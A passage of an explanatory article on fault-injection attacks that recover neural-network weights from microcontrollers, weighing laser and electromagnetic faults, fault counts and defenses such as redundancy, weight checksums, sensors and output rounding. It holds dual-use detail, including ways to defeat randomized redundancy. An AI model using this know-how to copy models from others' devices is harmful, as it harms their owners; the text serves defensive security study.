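Pulses at the same spot corrupted the same addresses after restarts and on different days. The memory chip was easy to attack because it lacked the error correction that larger integrated chips often include.

### Single bits and single instructions

Lasers are much more precise. Dumont and colleagues aimed one at a microcontroller's flash, the permanent memory where such chips keep a network's weights, as the processor read a 32-bit word. They could choose which bit to change by moving the beam, and the result was repeatable. With two beams, they changed two chosen bits at once. The stored word remained intact because the fault affected only the value being read. But the laser could only turn a 0 into a 1, which is called a bit-set fault. Such a fault can negate a floating-point weight only if the weight is positive.

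Hector and colleagues tried their safe-error attack on a real chip with the same kind of fault. Using 15 inputs, they recovered 90 percent of the top bits of a small digit classifier's weights. The attack took three hours at 0.15 seconds per run, or 72,000 runs, enough to test 600 eight-bit weights. Conditions were favorable because the researchers already knew the network and the chip signaled when to fire the laser.

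Neither laser experiment involved a network as large as those in *SNIFF*. The chip that Dumont and colleagues used has 128 kilobytes of flash memory, while ResNet-50 needs more than 23 megabytes even at one byte per weight. Devices that can hold such a network usually have more complex memory, so results from a small microcontroller may not carry over to them.

Researchers have more experience with another physical fault, the skipped instruction. *DeepLaser* (2018), the work on activation functions by Breier's group, used a laser to make a microcontroller skip instructions and simulated the effect on a full network. In the sigmoid function, a skip inverted the output, which is equivalent to flipping the sign of the neuron's whole sum. This reveals a logit but not the individual weights. Softmax was harder to fault in a meaningful way.

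An attacker who could skip a chosen product in the last layer would not need to flip a sign, since the skip lowers the log-odds by I_i w_ij, half as much as negation does. Experiments have come fairly close to this. Hommes, Dankbaar and colleagues (2026), in *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection*, describe earlier work in which electromagnetic pulses made a microcontroller skip instructions, including some that add biases. In their own experiments, they used such pulses to change one value inside a running network to a known number. They did this to trigger a hidden behavior they had planted in the network, not to read its weights.

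One of their targets was an instruction that multiplies two pairs of numbers and adds both products to a running sum. Skipping it in the last layer would remove two products at once, but an attacker could separate them with a second input. Suppose the two weights are 0.3 and −0.4. With features of 2 and 0.5, the skip lowers the log-odds by 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. With features of 1 and 2, the two products add up to 0.3 − 0.8 = −0.5, so removing them raises the log-odds by 0.5. The two equations

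2a + 0.5b = 0.4 and a + 2b = −0.5

have the single solution a = 0.3 and b = −0.4. On a device with 8-bit outputs, rounding would make the result approximate.

The physical attack most similar to *SNIFF* appears in a 2026 paper by Mun, Huh and Han. According to Hommes and colleagues, it uses electromagnetic faults to extract the output layer's weights and biases from a network on an 8-bit microcontroller. The paper's title refers to random bit flips, and Hommes and colleagues class the faults as uncontrolled, so the method presumably does not rely on negating one chosen value.

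### Thousands of faults in a row

Most attacks that aim at misclassification succeed with one or a few faults. Recovering the last layer of the ResNet-50 student takes at least 2,049 sign flips after the clean runs, or 20,490 with the published method, and each flip has to hit the right value.

If each fault hits its target with a probability of 99.9 percent, the chance that all 2,049 do so is only 13 percent. Failures are hard to recognize because a fault that has no effect looks like a weight of zero, and one that hits a neighboring product gives a plausible but wrong weight. The attacker can check each result by flipping the same feature's product in a second class, since the clean runs have already revealed the difference between the two weights, but this doubles the number of faults.

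Actual success rates are often far below 99.9 percent. Hommes and colleagues cite an experiment on a commercial accelerator, the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2, in which 21 percent of electromagnetic pulses caused a misclassification. At that rate, 2,049 successful faults would take about 9,800 attempts and 20,490 would take about 98,000. These estimates are optimistic for the attacker, because many faults can cause a misclassification but only one recovers a given weight.

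### Repeating the computation

The simplest defense is for the device to compute the result twice and release it only if the two answers agree. A sign flip during one of the computations makes the answers differ, so the attacker never sees the faulted probabilities.

Breier and colleagues listed the overhead of this and other defenses in 2020. Their table covers skipped instructions rather than sign flips, so its detection rates do not necessarily apply to the attack in the same paper.

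| Defense | Cost in time | Cost in chip area or memory | Coverage against skipped instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| N copies of the circuit | None | N times the area | Up to N − 1 faults |
| N repetitions in sequence | N times the time | None | Up to N − 1 faults |
| Software encoding | 75% more | About 65,000% more | Any number of skips, if no two are consecutive |
| Hardware sensor | None | 1.1% more | 97% of laser faults and 100% of electromagnetic ones |

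Software encoding replaces each arithmetic operation with a lookup in a table of protected values. A multiplication then takes seven clock cycles instead of four, a 75 percent increase. Each type of operation needs a 65-kilobyte table. The method works only for networks that use fixed-point numbers, which have a fixed number of digits after the point.

Hector and colleagues consider that most traditional defenses add too much overhead to protect a whole model. To block the attack in *SNIFF*, however, the device only has to repeat the last layer and compare the results. Faults in the public layers reveal nothing that clean runs would not, because they leave the shift symmetry intact. The last layer of the ResNet-50 student performs 20,480 multiplications, while the public layers use each of more than 23 million parameters at least once, so repeating the last layer adds less than 0.1 percent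 to the work. The repeated part has to include softmax, since otherwise the attacker could flip a logit's sign after the comparison.

This also affects which parts of a network designers should protect. Breier and colleagues mention a 2025 simulation in which duplicating only parts of a network, called selective redundancy, improved fault tolerance by about 96 percent. A designer who wants to prevent misclassification would probably start with the first layers, where faults do the most damage. That would leave the layer *SNIFF* targets unprotected.

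One weakness of repeating the computation to detect faults is that an alarm can itself reveal information. After a sign flip, an alarm shows only that the product was not zero. After a bit-set fault, it shows that the bit was 0, which is what the attacker wants to learn in a safe-error attack. A device that computes three times and returns the majority answer avoids this, because it gives the fault-free output whether or not the fault had an effect.

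The other weakness is that an attacker may be able to cause the same fault in both computations. Hommes and colleagues tested a defense that makes this harder by adding random numbers. To multiply a feature I by a weight w, the device picks a random number r and computes

(I + r)w − rw

The device then repeats the calculation with a different r and compares the results. Take a feature of 2 and a weight of 0.3. With r = 5, the result is 2.1 − 1.5 = 0.6, and with r = 3 it is 1.5 − 0.9 = 0.6. If the attacker flips the sign of the first product both times, the results are −3.6 and −2.4. Because these differ, the device detects the fault. Plain repetition would have missed it, since both results would have been −0.6. The defense suits integers better than floats, because rounding can make two float results differ slightly even without a fault.

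The randomized version replaces one instruction with ten and slows the network about tenfold, though a designer could again limit it to the last layer. It assumes that a fault affects only one of the two calculations. In simulation, Hommes and colleagues found eight pairs of instructions that an attacker could skip to defeat it. They could not confirm this on the chip because their equipment could not produce two strong pulses close enough together.

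### Checking the stored weights

Repeating the computation in any form doesn't help if the attacker has flipped the weight in memory, because both computations read the same wrong weight and give the same wrong answer. The device needs a separate check on the weights.

Breier and colleagues describe several defenses. *RADAR* stores a two-bit checksum for each group of weights and verifies it while the network runs. On ResNet-18 it detected 96.1 percent of attacks, with about 1 percent more computation and 5.6 kilobytes of extra memory. *HASHTAG* uses cryptographic hashes instead. Error-correcting memory typically repairs a single wrong bit in a word, so it would undo a lone sign flip but not the mass corruption that an electromagnetic pulse causes.

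Repeating the computation is still necessary alongside weight checks, which catch faults that persist. In the laser experiments the stored data never changed, so a weight check would detect an error only if it read the memory during the fault. Repetition catches such faults because they last for only one computation.

Other defenses look for a fault's effects. *DeepDyve* uses small networks to verify the main network's output, and *ALERT* looks for abnormal neuron activity. Both could easily miss a sign flip in the last layer, because flipping a typical product there causes no abnormal neuron activity and changes the logit by only about 0.03, which is less than the normal disagreement between two networks.

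Checks on weights also do not cover the program that uses them. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Compiled Models, Built-In Exploits* that developers increasingly compile networks into standalone programs, and show that bit flips can attack these programs too. A hash would have to include the program's code as well as its weights.

### Detecting the disturbance

A hardware sensor detects the physical disturbance rather than its effect on the data. The one in the 2020 table responds to sudden voltage changes on the chip's surface, so the designer does not need to modify the network. It would probably miss Rowhammer, which uses ordinary memory accesses, but Rowhammer does not work on the flash memory of small microcontrollers.

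How well a sensor protects the weights depends on what the device does after an alarm. If the sensor catches 97 percent of laser faults and the device merely withholds the output each time, an attacker who keeps trying gets 2,049 faults past it in about 68,000 attempts. If the device instead shuts down permanently at the first alarm, each device yields an average of only 0.03 undetected faults, and the attacker would need about 66,000 devices. The drawback of permanent shutdown is that a false alarm would permanently disable an honest customer's device.

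Random variation between runs also raises the number of faults an attacker needs. Hector and colleagues estimate that an attacker would need at least 1,000 faulted runs per input to average out their random scaling. If the same were true for sign flips, recovering the ResNet-50 student's last layer would take about two million faulted runs.

### Revealing less in the output

Even with these fault defenses, an attacker can build a functionally equivalent copy of the ResNet-50 student with 2,049 clean runs. The defenses protect only the 2,049 shift numbers, which have no effect on the output. A company that wants to prevent copying therefore needs a defense that also works against ordinary queries. The company can fine-tune the public layers so that the attacker no longer knows the features, or make the device reveal less.

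Rounding the probabilities to whole percentages makes the attack harder. Flipping a typical product of 0.015 changes a probability by at most 0.0075, which is less than the rounding step of 0.01, so a single pair of runs reveals little about the weight. The attacker could average over inputs, but would need about 30 to estimate such a weight to within 10 percent, even if the class's probability were close to one half for every input. This would raise the minimum number of faults from 2,049 to about 61,000. Solving for the weights from clean runs would also take more queries, and most users would hardly notice the rounding.

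Returning only the label goes further by withholding the probabilities used in both the fault formula and the clean-run equations, and it adds no computing time. But it protects less on a device the attacker owns than on a remote server, because the attacker can also measure the hardware. *A Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Non-Fully Connected Deep Neural Networks* (2024) combines labels with physical measurements from a microcontroller. The attacker uses the measurements to split the network into linear parts, then recovers each part's weights from labels alone, without injecting any faults.
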